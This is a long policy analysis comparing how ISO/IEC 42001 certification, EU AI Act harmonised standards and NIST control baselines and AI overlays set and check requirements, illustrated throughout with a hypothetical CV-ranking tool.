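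Many of the rules protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not advise clients on their management systems, carry out their internal audits or certify its own wholly owned subsidiaries. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban on consulting to AI, information security, data protection and risk management. It also bars auditors from recommending specific solutions, although they may point out opportunities for improvement.

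Other rules require an auditor to have at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year's related to AI systems. The audit team must collectively know all the controls in Annex A. People with this background are scarce, so during a transition period that runs into 2027, prospective team leaders can count three audits of information security systems in place of the three AI audits otherwise expected. *LAAF* dates the start of accredited certification to 2024–2025, so the earliest certificates probably predate ISO/IEC 42006.

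Auditors first review the client's documents and readiness, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a client must correct any major nonconformity before it can receive a certificate, but needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one.

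### What an auditor can and cannot reject

An auditor can reject a statement of applicability that gives no reason for leaving out a control. The auditor can also object if the statement contains no measure for a risk the maker has identified, because ISO requires the statement to reflect all identified risks. Contradictions are also grounds for rejection, such as when the maker rates bias against women as a high risk but excludes testing as unnecessary. If the maker claims to test every release, the auditor can ask for the test report for last month's release.

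An auditor will find it much harder to reject a judgement that the maker has made consistently. An auditor who thinks 8 points is too generous has no clause to cite if the figure fits the maker's policy and breaks no legal requirement the auditor can identify. The auditor also cannot insist on a particular fairness test.

Even written evidence is not always available. ISO notes that a requirement to "determine" something does not by itself require the organisation to document it. Many clauses use that verb, including those on the organisation's context and interested parties. The auditor may therefore have to rely on interviews to learn whether the maker ever considered applicants.

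The maker can also withhold material. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier asks before the audit whether any information is too confidential to show, and ISO gives source code and raw data as examples. If the certifier decides that it cannot audit the system adequately without this information, the audit cannot go ahead until the maker grants access. Otherwise, the maker may obtain a certificate without any auditor having seen the tool's training data.

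Auditors of information security have more guidance than auditors of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024), which sets rules for bodies that certify information security management systems, includes an annex on how to review the controls a client has implemented. ISO/IEC 42006, the corresponding standard for AI, has annexes on audit time and certificate layout but none on reviewing controls. Two AI auditors could therefore reasonably disagree about how much evidence is needed to show that a bias test is being used properly.

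### The organisation chooses the certificate's scope

ISO allows a management system to cover a whole organisation or only certain functions or sections, so a company with ten AI products can seek a certificate for the unit that makes one of them. In the standard, "organization" then means only the part the system covers, and "top management" means whoever directs that part. If the CV tool's maker had only its data preparation team certified, the head of that team would count as top management, and the people who decide when to release the tool could be outside the system.

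The maker has to take account of its circumstances and of interested parties' requirements when it sets the scope of its management system, and the certificate has to state that scope. But no clause requires the maker to include its riskiest product. The bank's procurement staff may notice that a certificate covers only data preparation in one office. The shop owner is more likely to see the words "ISO 42001 certified" on a website and not check what the certificate covers.

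The defence of partial scopes is that a large company can build a system in one unit, learn from it and extend it, while a rule that covered the whole company from the first day might put many companies off. This is a good argument for allowing partial scopes, but a weaker one for letting the company choose which part to cover without regard to risk. A committee could require the scope to include every system that the company itself rates as high-risk and still let the company choose the controls.

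ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a customer can ask for that version and see which controls the maker left out. The maker doesn't have to publish it, however, because the standard requires only that the necessary controls be available to interested parties "as appropriate".

### The certificate covers the organisation and not the product

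*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate does not show that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act. CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, in March 2026, but the Commission has found that the standard does not match the Act's requirements.

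Nobody seriously disputes these limits. ISO's drafting rules deliberately exclude product requirements, and every certificate must include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. People disagree about how useful such a certificate is to someone who is buying a product or being ranked by one.

Management systems have an advantage over product tests, which go out of date quickly. If the CV tool's maker changes the underlying language model every few months, a test of the March version is little evidence about the September one, but a working management system requires the maker to reassess the risks when it makes a significant change. The advantage depends on how good the maker's tests are, and the auditor has least power over that.

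The two kinds of assessment can also be combined. ISO says that a product certification scheme can use the management system certificate as one component and so avoid repeating tests. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for assessing the technical properties of a single AI application. For AI that controls physical machines, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) similarly proposes leaving the audit result unchanged and adding a separate technical diagnosis. It tests the method retrospectively on an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi, so the test cannot show whether the method would have given warning beforehand. All these proposals are based on the premise that a buyer who wants to judge the tool needs evidence about the tool itself.

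### Flexibility, small firms and continual improvement

The main argument for selectable controls is that a single list would not suit every organisation. A bank that buys a finished tool has little use for a control on documenting model design, and a developer with no outside data suppliers gains nothing from a procedure for vetting them. The statement of applicability lets each organisation exclude the controls it does not need, and an auditor, customer or court can later examine its written reasons. This is better than the arrangement in ETSI's AI standard, which lets organisations ignore a recommendation without having to explain why.

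ISO also argues that the approach suits organisations of any size, and its definition of an organisation includes sole traders. The controls scale down well, but the process does so less easily. The shop owner would need criteria, assessments, a statement of applicability and a management review for a tool that ranks a few dozen CVs a year. The owner could not impartially audit their own work, and the certifier may not do the internal audit either, so the shop would have to pay two outside parties. In practice a shop is better served by a certified supplier, but it is then again a buyer who has to interpret someone else's certificate.

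Defenders also say that the standard pushes organisations to improve every year, whereas a fixed minimum lets them stop once they have met it. Maker B would have to monitor its results, set objectives and deal with the causes of failures, and an outside auditor would check each year whether it had. But the policy commits Maker B to improving its management system, and ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Maker B could make its records more complete and its reviews more punctual each year while the gap between men's and women's scores stayed at 5 points. Studies of firms certified to older ISO standards give some indication of how often better management systems also improve results.

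## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act: common requirements with open terms

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and an auditor who disagrees usually has no clause to cite. The EU AI Act gives every supplier of a high-risk system the same duties, but it also leaves much of their content open. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the Act covers the product as well as the organisation, does not let a supplier drop a duty by writing a justification, and allows a public authority to overrule the supplier's judgement. Harmonised standards are meant to make the open parts of these duties precise enough to follow.

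### How a standard gains legal effect

The Act calls the supplier of a system its "provider" and a customer that uses it a "deployer". Articles 8 to 15 contain the essential requirements, which state what a high-risk system must achieve without prescribing a technical solution. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system.

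Under Article 40, an AI system that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard on logging, for example, creates no presumption that the system meets the requirements on biased data. Authorities can rebut the presumption, but they have to show what is wrong with the system. A provider that uses its own method instead has to show that the method is adequate.

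Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" as a substitute for harmonised standards if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards, but they are harder to depart from because a provider that does so has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

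Article 43 determines who checks the system. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated for this work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Effect of following harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body | The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied standards or common specifications |
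| Recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | None on the route |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names | Where product law allows self-assessment to manufacturers that follow standards, they also need standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's essential requirements |

The maker of the CV tool therefore does its own assessment, whether or not it follows a standard. Following a standard saves it the work of defending its own methods. For a biometric system, following a standard can also remove the need for an outside assessor, so a weak standard would do more damage there.

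### What "appropriate" leaves open

Under Article 8, providers must take account of the system's intended purpose when they meet the requirements. Most of the articles that follow contain at least one term whose meaning depends on that purpose.

| Article | Duty of every provider | Open term | Question for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" | How large a gap between men's and women's scores is tolerable? |
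| 10 | Manage training and test data | Data must be "sufficiently representative" | How many CVs from nurses trained abroad are enough? |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" | Should the log keep every score or only the final ranking? |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Measures must be "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context | Does a recruiter need to see why a CV ranked low? |
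| 15 | Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The level must be "appropriate" | How many qualified applicants may the tool miss? |

The duty in each row is a fixed minimum, and the level is context-specific. The maker of the CV tool answers these questions first, but a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, can overrule it. For example, the authority can find an 8-point gap between men and women unacceptable and order the maker to correct or withdraw the tool.

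The Act sets some exact minimums. A remote biometric identification system must log the start and end of each use, the database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. In most cases, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could be this specific because the rules cover one narrow use, as do the EU's rules for HIV tests.

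The rule on keeping logs applies to all high-risk systems and combines a context-specific requirement with a fixed minimum in one sentence. Providers must retain the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The six-month minimum protects applicants if a provider considers a much shorter period, such as a week, appropriate.

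### What the Commission asked for

The details of the standards should follow from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a 2023 request. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, which correspond roughly to Articles 9 to 15, Article 17 and conformity assessment. The standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

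Under the request, standards "may" also include vertical specifications for particular sectors. Where they cannot consider each purpose separately, they must at least offer a range of technical options for manufacturers to choose from, possibly with guidance on how to choose. A committee therefore does not have to write a standard for recruitment, but it must do more than repeat that robustness must be appropriate.

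The European Commission's standardisation request requires standards that make providers select, declare and measure suitable accuracy metrics. Committees should set metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". According to its general part, the request also contains specific requirements for vertical specifications on human oversight, but the section on oversight has none.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, set out its expectations for the standards in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). The JRC called for "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" requirements that apply across sectors as far as possible, with additions for particular sectors or types of system when necessary. Guidance alone cannot support a presumption of conformity, and a long list of abstract requirements would be counterproductive.

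It is hard for a general standard to be precise when the right answer varies with the use. Where a standard cannot specify the result precisely, the JRC's solution is to specify the procedure. For accuracy, for example, it expects rules on how a provider chooses between metrics, what evidence the provider has to produce and how it reports the result, rather than a named metric and limit for every high-risk system. This approach works better for some subjects than for others.

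### Logging, where the combination works

The JRC accepts that no horizontal standard can list every event that every system should record, because the choice depends on the system's use, its risks and the volume of data. It proposes a minimum set of data points for all systems, such as timestamps, software versions, user actions and decisions, and some details of the machine-learning model. Each provider would then write a logging plan for its own system, following common rules for choosing events and for testing and documenting the result.

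For the CV tool, the minimum required logs would record when the tool ranked a CV, which version ranked it and what the recruiter did next. The plan might add the scores for each part of a CV, which would help the bank find patterns across thousands of applications. It would also have to address privacy, because the logs would hold personal data about applicants who were not hired.

This combination works because a timestamp means the same thing in every system, is easy to record and causes few problems in any use. The ban on shared passwords suits household devices for similar reasons. An assessor can also test the plan by picking a rejected applicant and asking the maker to reconstruct what happened.

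*prEN 18229-1*, CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on logging, went out for comment in May 2026. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of an AI system's functioning from its logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

The draft requires every system to record events automatically. The main purposes are the same for all providers: to identify situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, to support monitoring after sale, and to help deployers monitor the system. Biometric identification has further requirements. Each provider then answers set questions about the hazards of its own system, and the answers determine what else it must do. For example, if a harm is irreversible, the logs must last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

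Even the yes-or-no question of whether a harm is reversible leaves room for judgement. An applicant who misses out on a job because of a biased ranking can find another, but will probably never get that one. Only a maker that calls this harm irreversible has to keep its logs for as long as such cases take to surface, which may be well over six months. Any disagreement is still narrow, and an authority can see exactly which answer to challenge.

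### Robustness, where it strains

A system is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change. The Act requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but does not specify which changes matter. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable, and which disturbances the system must withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the model.

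The paper compares two image classifiers that detect disease. Both use the same broad type of neural network, but one looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides and the other for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Researchers tested the cancer system against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images, each at three strengths. Another team trained the tuberculosis system on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and checked whether it still worked on American ones. Either system could pass its own test but fail the one used for the other.

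The CV tool has the same problem. Suppose its scores, out of 100, change by less than 1 point when testers add spelling mistakes, but by 12 points when they put the same text into a two-column layout. A maker that tests only spelling could report that the tool is robust. Even if a horizontal standard required the maker to choose relevant disturbances, justify the choice, set a limit and record the result, the maker could do all of this without testing layouts.

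The JRC expects standards to define criteria for selecting robustness measures and the conditions for testing them, but accepts that they may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness in every system. Tamponi and colleagues consider it "hardly feasible" for requirements to be both generic and context-sensitive. They overstate the JRC's position when they report that it allows sector-specific provisions only when "strictly" necessary, because the wording in the brief is "when necessary". Requirements can also be both generic and context-sensitive, as they are for logging. The objection is sound for robustness, because there is no test that every system should obviously pass, comparable to the timestamp requirement in logging.

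They propose keeping horizontal standards for shared principles and terms, and adding domain-specific standards that list the likely disturbances in each field. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practice, benchmarks and test environments, to which providers could contribute new methods. The repository could help a small provider that doesn't know where to start. But it would be informative only, so following it would bring no presumption of conformity. Providers might also propose the tests that their own tools pass.

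Bisconti and Galisai support a similar structure, in which the horizontal tests contain "hooks" where sector profiles set their own limits. A profile for clinical triage could set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated ranges of disease prevalence, and a rail profile could use the same tests with different limits. Laboratories could then reuse their tools and skills across sectors. Stating the prevalence ranges addresses the problem in the earlier accuracy example, where one tool gave very different results depending on how many applicants were qualified.

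The two papers agree that AI standards need both a horizontal layer and a sector-specific one. They differ on how useful a horizontal standard is before the sector layer exists. Bisconti and Galisai think it already gives providers and assessors a common language and comparable evidence. Tamponi and colleagues fear that its directions will be so general that they encourage superficial compliance.

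This disagreement already matters for recruitment, because none of the related standards listed in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft on quality management, covers it. Each covers either a topic, such as bias or cybersecurity, or a technique, such as language processing or computer vision. A horizontal standard would still require the maker to record that it tested spelling and not layouts. An authority could then question the omission, but applicants with two-column CVs would depend on someone doing so.

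### How machinery standards divide the work

European machinery standards have long used three layers, called types A, B and C.

| Type | What it covers | Example for machines | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Principles for all machines | Risk assessment and risk reduction (EN ISO 12100) | Risk management (prEN 18228) |
| B | One safety aspect or safeguard across many machines | Safe distances from moving parts, emergency stops | Logging, bias and cybersecurity |
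| C | One machine or group of machines | Industrial robots | None for recruitment |

A type C standard can depart from a type A or B standard, and where it does, it takes precedence for the machines it covers. The values in a type B standard are therefore defaults, not true minimums. Following a type A standard alone does not establish that a machine meets the law's requirements, because it gives a method rather than a finished solution. A type C standard comes closest to a complete solution for the hazards it covers.

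Manufacturers of machines without a type C standard combine types A and B with their own risk assessment, which supports the view that horizontal standards are useful on their own. But type B standards can contain exact figures, because people's arms and fingers vary little from one factory to another. A committee can calculate, for example, how far a guard must be from a blade if the guard's openings are wide enough for a hand. Horizontal AI standards leave more for the sector layer to settle, because there is no similar way to calculate an acceptable rate of missed applicants.

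That layer takes a lot of work to write. Committees have written hundreds of type C standards over several decades, and each required people who knew the machine. A type C standard for CV-ranking tools would need recruiters, discrimination lawyers and statisticians, who would have to agree on limits that AI committees have so far avoided setting.

### What changed where the Act overlaps with product law

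The same dispute between common and sector-specific rules reached lawmakers in 2026. Some AI systems are parts of products that already have their own EU safety laws, which Annex I of the Act lists in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's requirements apply directly alongside the product law. For products under Section B, hardly any of the Act applies directly, and lawmakers have to write corresponding requirements into the product law.

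The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices, toys and lifts in Section A. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs where lawmakers give their reasons, contain both sides of the argument.

The case for applying the Act directly is that it covers risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and a lack of transparency, and so complements product law rather than duplicating it. For example, a traditional machinery standard may specify how quickly a press has to stop when a camera detects a hand. The AI Act's data requirements would also lead the manufacturer to check whether the camera system's training images included gloves and dark skin. Because the Act is a horizontal law, the same requirements would apply to every manufacturer.

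The case for a sectoral approach is that the two laws might overlap and machinery has specific features. The press manufacturer already has a risk assessment, technical documentation and inspectors who understand presses. A second law can require the manufacturer to document the same camera twice, and general AI rules do not specify how quickly a press must stop.

Under the amendment, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law. These must reflect the AI Act's essential requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and keep a consistent level of protection. Until the machinery law has its own standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows the horizontal standards written for the AI Act is presumed to conform to the new machinery requirements.

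For products that stay in Section A, the European Parliament and Council chose a narrower solution. The Commission can limit particular duties under the Act where product law protects people at least as well, provided overall protection does not fall. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It must also ask the standards bodies for documents that help manufacturers satisfy both laws. Medical device makers may end up with something close to a type C standard this way.

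The compromise moved machinery to sectoral law but kept the principle that protection must stay equivalent to the Act's. Whether protection stays equivalent will depend on how the Commission drafts the rules. Copying the word "appropriate" into the machinery law would formally preserve the Act's level of protection, but press manufacturers would be no clearer about what they must do.

### EN 18286 and why ISO/IEC 42001 did not suffice

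The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, concerns the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC adopted it in July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

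CEN-CENELEC could have adapted ISO/IEC 42001. Smith reports in the article *prEN 18286* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the law. The JRC gives two reasons for the mismatch. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The standards also focus on the organisation, while the Act regulates a product from its design to its use after sale.

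The criticism is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of how a system affects individuals. But the standard lets the organisation decide how much weight to give that assessment. The JRC itself found some of the standard's clauses worth reusing, and the draft of EN 18286 contains several in modified form.

The draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in October 2025 shows how the European design differs.

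| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Meet the organisation's AI objectives and applicable requirements | Comply with the AI Act |
| Scope | Activities the organisation selects | A stated set of AI systems |
| Main choice | Which controls are necessary | How to show that each essential requirement is met |
| Limits for tests | Set by the organisation | Set by the provider, in verifiable form |

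The European draft has no list of optional controls and no statement of applicability. For each essential requirement, the provider chooses among cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards and its own technical solution. If it uses other standards or its own solution, it has to justify the choice and supply objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a provider leave out a bias control if it explains why, but the European draft requires the provider to explain how it knows that its bias control is good enough.

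The provider must also translate the law into complete, unambiguous and verifiable requirements for each system. Test plans need numerical limits or other verifiable acceptance criteria. The provider tests and validates the system before release, controls its suppliers, reviews planned and unintended changes, monitors the system after sale and reports serious incidents. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so the provider could have to notify an authority if the CV tool discriminates unlawfully.

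The draft is less strict about consultation. Providers "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, but under the drafting rules they can skip this step and still conform. The recruitment example below that sentence, however, calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives.

Annex ZA of a harmonised standard lists the legal provisions that the standard covers. In the October 2025 draft, the annex lists all thirteen elements of a quality management system in Article 17(1), from the compliance strategy to staff responsibilities. The draft covers the risk management element only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9, so a provider cannot get the full benefit from this standard alone.

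The annex marks Article 17(2) as "not covered". Under this paragraph, implementation should be proportionate to the provider's size, without lowering the rigour or protection that the Act requires. A CV-tool company with eight employees may simplify its procedures, but the draft gives it no presumption that it has simplified them by the right amount. The annex also does not list Article 17(3) and (4), which let providers use quality systems they already run under product or financial law.

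Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the essential requirements and does not mention Article 17, which is in another section of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's annex nevertheless treats Article 17 as eligible for the presumption, and the 2026 amendment to Article 40 also refers to a presumption for the section containing Article 17. A court might have to settle whether the presumption covers Article 17, but authorities are unlikely to penalise a provider for following a standard that the Commission has cited.

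### The CV tool under the scheme

Suppose the maker launches a new tool in 2028. It sets up a quality management system under EN 18286 and goes through the essential requirements one by one. If the Commission has cited the logging standard by then, the maker can follow it for Article 12. It measures accuracy with metrics it chooses and must declare the results in the instructions for use. No step requires an outside assessor, so the maker completes its own assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, the label on products that meet EU requirements.

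The hospital, the bank and the shop receive the same tool with the same logs and instructions. As deployers, they also have duties of their own, which include assigning a competent person to oversee the tool and telling applicants that they are using it. The rejected applicant should therefore find out that software ranked their CV. The shop owner probably has to be the competent person, and will depend on how clearly the maker has written the instructions.

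If the tool scores men 5 points higher than women, no standard currently specifies whether that gap is acceptable. Maker A can still set its limit at 3 points and Maker B at 8. The law now requires Maker B to defend its limit, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. In practice, Maker B may never have to do so, because an authority has to examine the file first.

Under the 2026 amendment, a tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly after that date. A maker that replaces the underlying language model every few months would probably have to comply soon, but one that makes no significant changes could keep selling the tool to the bank and the shop without complying. If the tool is intended for public authorities, which may include a public hospital, the maker has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

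### Who fills in the open terms

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, with Danish Standards as its secretariat, drafts the harmonised standards. If it set a limit on score gaps between groups of applicants, it would decide how much inequality in recruitment the law tolerates. That decision is political as well as technical, and industry has more people and money to spend on committee work than applicants do.

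The European Commission tried to correct the balance in its request by requiring regular reports on how the standards bodies have involved small firms and civil society, and by stressing that public authorities should take part at every stage. Some outside groups do participate. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But participation alone does not show how much influence a group had.

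The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it also reviews each standard the committees finish and cites it only after a positive assessment. This review can catch a standard that fails to cover the law, but because it happens after the drafting, the public still can't see from it which members proposed a limit or who argued against it.

The public has a better claim to see the finished standard. In March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission acknowledges in its request that people can ask for access to them. An applicants' group could therefore read a limit on score gaps in a standard and campaign against it. Maker B's 8 points would instead be in a technical file, which an authority can demand but a rejected applicant generally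 cannot.

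## NIST baselines, overlays and profiles: a starting set adjusted to use

Under the EU AI Act, a provider starts with a general duty, such as reaching "appropriate" accuracy, and works out which measures satisfy it. A US federal agency securing a computer system instead starts with a baseline, a long list of controls that NIST has already chosen. The agency then adds, removes and adjusts controls to suit the system, a process NIST calls tailoring.

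NIST also publishes frameworks, which list outcomes and leave the choice of controls to the reader. A profile selects or ranks a framework's outcomes for a particular sector, technology or organisation. An organisation using a profile can usually skip an outcome without giving a reason, whereas a federal agency has to start from a baseline and explain what it removes. People often confuse baselines with profiles because NIST writes both and users adapt both.

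### Three baselines, chosen by the impact of a failure

NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, has more than a thousand entries. No system needs them all, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, sorts some of them into three security baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and a privacy baseline that applies at every impact level.

To find a system's impact level, an agency rates the possible harm to its own work and to individuals if somebody disclosed the system's information, altered it or cut off access to it. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline.

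| Baseline | Worst effect of a failure | Number of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 149 |
| Moderate | Serious | 287 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 370 |

These totals include "enhancements", which strengthen a basic control. For access control alone, the low baseline has 11 entries and the high baseline has 46, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an online copy of the catalogue. For example, the moderate and high baselines require users to log out after a period of inactivity, but myctrl.tools lists monitoring accounts for unusual activity only in the high baseline.

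Federal agencies, and contractors that run systems on their behalf, must use the baselines, except for national security systems, which follow separate rules. A federal standard, FIPS 200, sets general minimum requirements in 17 areas, such as access control and incident response, which agencies must meet by choosing and tailoring a baseline. NIST says the privacy baseline supports agencies' duties under a White House budget office policy. The bank, the shop and a private hospital can use the same documents, but no general law requires them to.

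NIST calls the baselines a starting point, and an agency can remove a control that does not fit. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, less accurately calls them "minimum sets of controls". The fixed minimum is the 17 general requirements and the duty to choose a baseline, tailor it and record the result.

The impact level measures only the harm from a security failure. If the CV tool works as its maker intended and still ranks women lower, nobody has disclosed, altered or blocked anything, so the bias does not obviously raise the tool's impact level.

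### How an agency tailors a baseline

Suppose the hospital belongs to a federal agency, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, and rates the CV tool as moderate impact because it holds applicants' personal data. The hospital starts with 287 controls, which it then tailors in a six-part process.

| Part of tailoring | What the agency does | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Common controls | Identifies controls that another department already provides | The security office already controls entry to the server room |
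| Scoping | Removes controls that have nothing to apply to | The tool has no wireless connection, so the wireless control drops out |
| Compensating controls | Replaces a control with an equivalent one | The tool cannot lock accounts itself, so the hospital puts it behind a login service that can |
| Parameters | Fills in values that the catalogue leaves blank | The service locks an account after five failed logins |
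| Supplements | Adds controls for risks the baseline misses | Staff test the tool with CVs that contain hidden instructions |
| Implementation details | Explains how a control works in this system | The plan names who reviews access rights |

An agency may not remove a control merely because it is inconvenient. It must record its reasons for removing a control in the system's security plan, and a senior official, called the authorising official, decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

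An organisation following ISO/IEC 42001 designs its own controls first and then checks them against a list. The federal hospital starts with the list, so a control stays on it even if nobody thinks about it. This keeps controls from being forgotten, which matters when the staff who run the tool know little about security. It also creates unnecessary work if the hospital keeps controls only because removing them requires an explanation.

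As under ISO/IEC 42001, an assessor may be unable to reject a lenient number chosen by the organisation. For example, the NIST catalogue requires a limit on failed logins but lets the organisation set it, so a hospital that allowed 50 attempts would still have specified a limit. How well agencies have carried out tailored baselines is a separate question from how well the approach is designed.

### Control overlays for AI

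An overlay is a published set of controls that somebody has already tailored for a class of systems. Using one can spare hospitals, benefits offices and laboratories from each repeating much of the same work to tailor a baseline for AI. Ross and Pillitteri describe overlays as a way to customise baselines for particular communities, technologies and operating environments.

NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI. It starts from the view that AI systems mostly need the same security controls as other software, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides from a public meeting in April. The method has four steps:

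1. Choose a use case.
2. Assess the security risks that AI creates in it.
3. Find the gaps between those risks and the controls that organisations already have.
4. Select controls for the gaps and tailor them.

The first overlay covers predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or score rather than generate text or images. In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) proposes two use cases for it. One is software that predicts when equipment will fail. The other is software that scans candidates' résumés, predicts how well they will do and automates the first round of screening, which makes it almost identical to the CV tool.

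For the risk assessment, NIST uses its own catalogue of attacks on machine learning and maps each attack to controls. One attack is poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from. The résumé model learns from the results of interviews and hires, so false entries in those records could change how it scores later applicants.

To find the gaps, NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. Of the eleven example controls in the outline, five are in that baseline and six are additions.

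| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the outline adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | Consider separate identities for training, ranking and monitoring |
| Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets |
| Quality metrics | No | Do not expect to deploy a model that misses the organisation's own metrics |
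| Preventing exfiltration | No | Test whether an attacker can extract training data through the tool |

In the outline, an overlay can change a control's requirement, its parameters or the accompanying discussion. None of the eleven examples changes the wording of a requirement, and only vulnerability scanning gets new parameters. The rest of the AI-specific material is in the discussion, which in SP 800-53 explains a control without adding to what it requires. An assessor could therefore report the hospital for giving the tool excessive access, but could hardly report it for failing to "consider" separate identities.

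The outline is an early draft, and NIST lists almost fifty more controls that it may include, including ones on consent, input checks and the origin of components. But if later drafts keep the same balance, the overlay will mostly explain how to apply ordinary security controls to AI. That would fit NIST's view that AI and other systems need similar controls, and assessors could keep using their existing procedures.

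The assumption about the moderate baseline also clearly separates the general requirements in the baseline from those the overlay adds for AI. This works for the federal hospital. But the shop owner has never put 287 controls in place, so an overlay alone would give the shop advice on attacks against models but none on ordinary passwords and backups. NIST has asked readers to suggest other assumptions.

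NIST plans five volumes. IR 8605 will explain the method, and four overlays will follow: predictive AI (8605A), generative AI (8605B), developers (8605C), and AI agents, alone or in groups (8605D). NIST intended to publish drafts of the first two by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In October, its project page still listed the January outline as the current text for predictive AI.

In November, NIST (2026) also released a draft of a new edition of the attack catalogue behind the method. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents, and comments are due by 18 December. The predictive overlay maps its controls from the 2025 edition, so parts of that mapping may need revisiting. The volume on agents would presumably build on the new edition.

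### From COSAiS to COSIS

The overlay project, originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026. The name changed because of a presidential order of 29 September, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

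The new name has not changed what the project covers. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five use cases, including the predictive models in the January outline, and explains that earlier publications keep their old wording. A program that predicts when a pump will fail therefore now counts as "super intelligence" in new federal documents. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Suppliers looking for the current documents have to search under both names.

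### Frameworks and profiles

NIST's two main frameworks for this subject describe results that an organisation should achieve. The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) has 106 detailed outcomes, called subcategories, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One subcategory is that the organisation manages identities and credentials for authorised users, services and hardware. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has 72 subcategories under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results.

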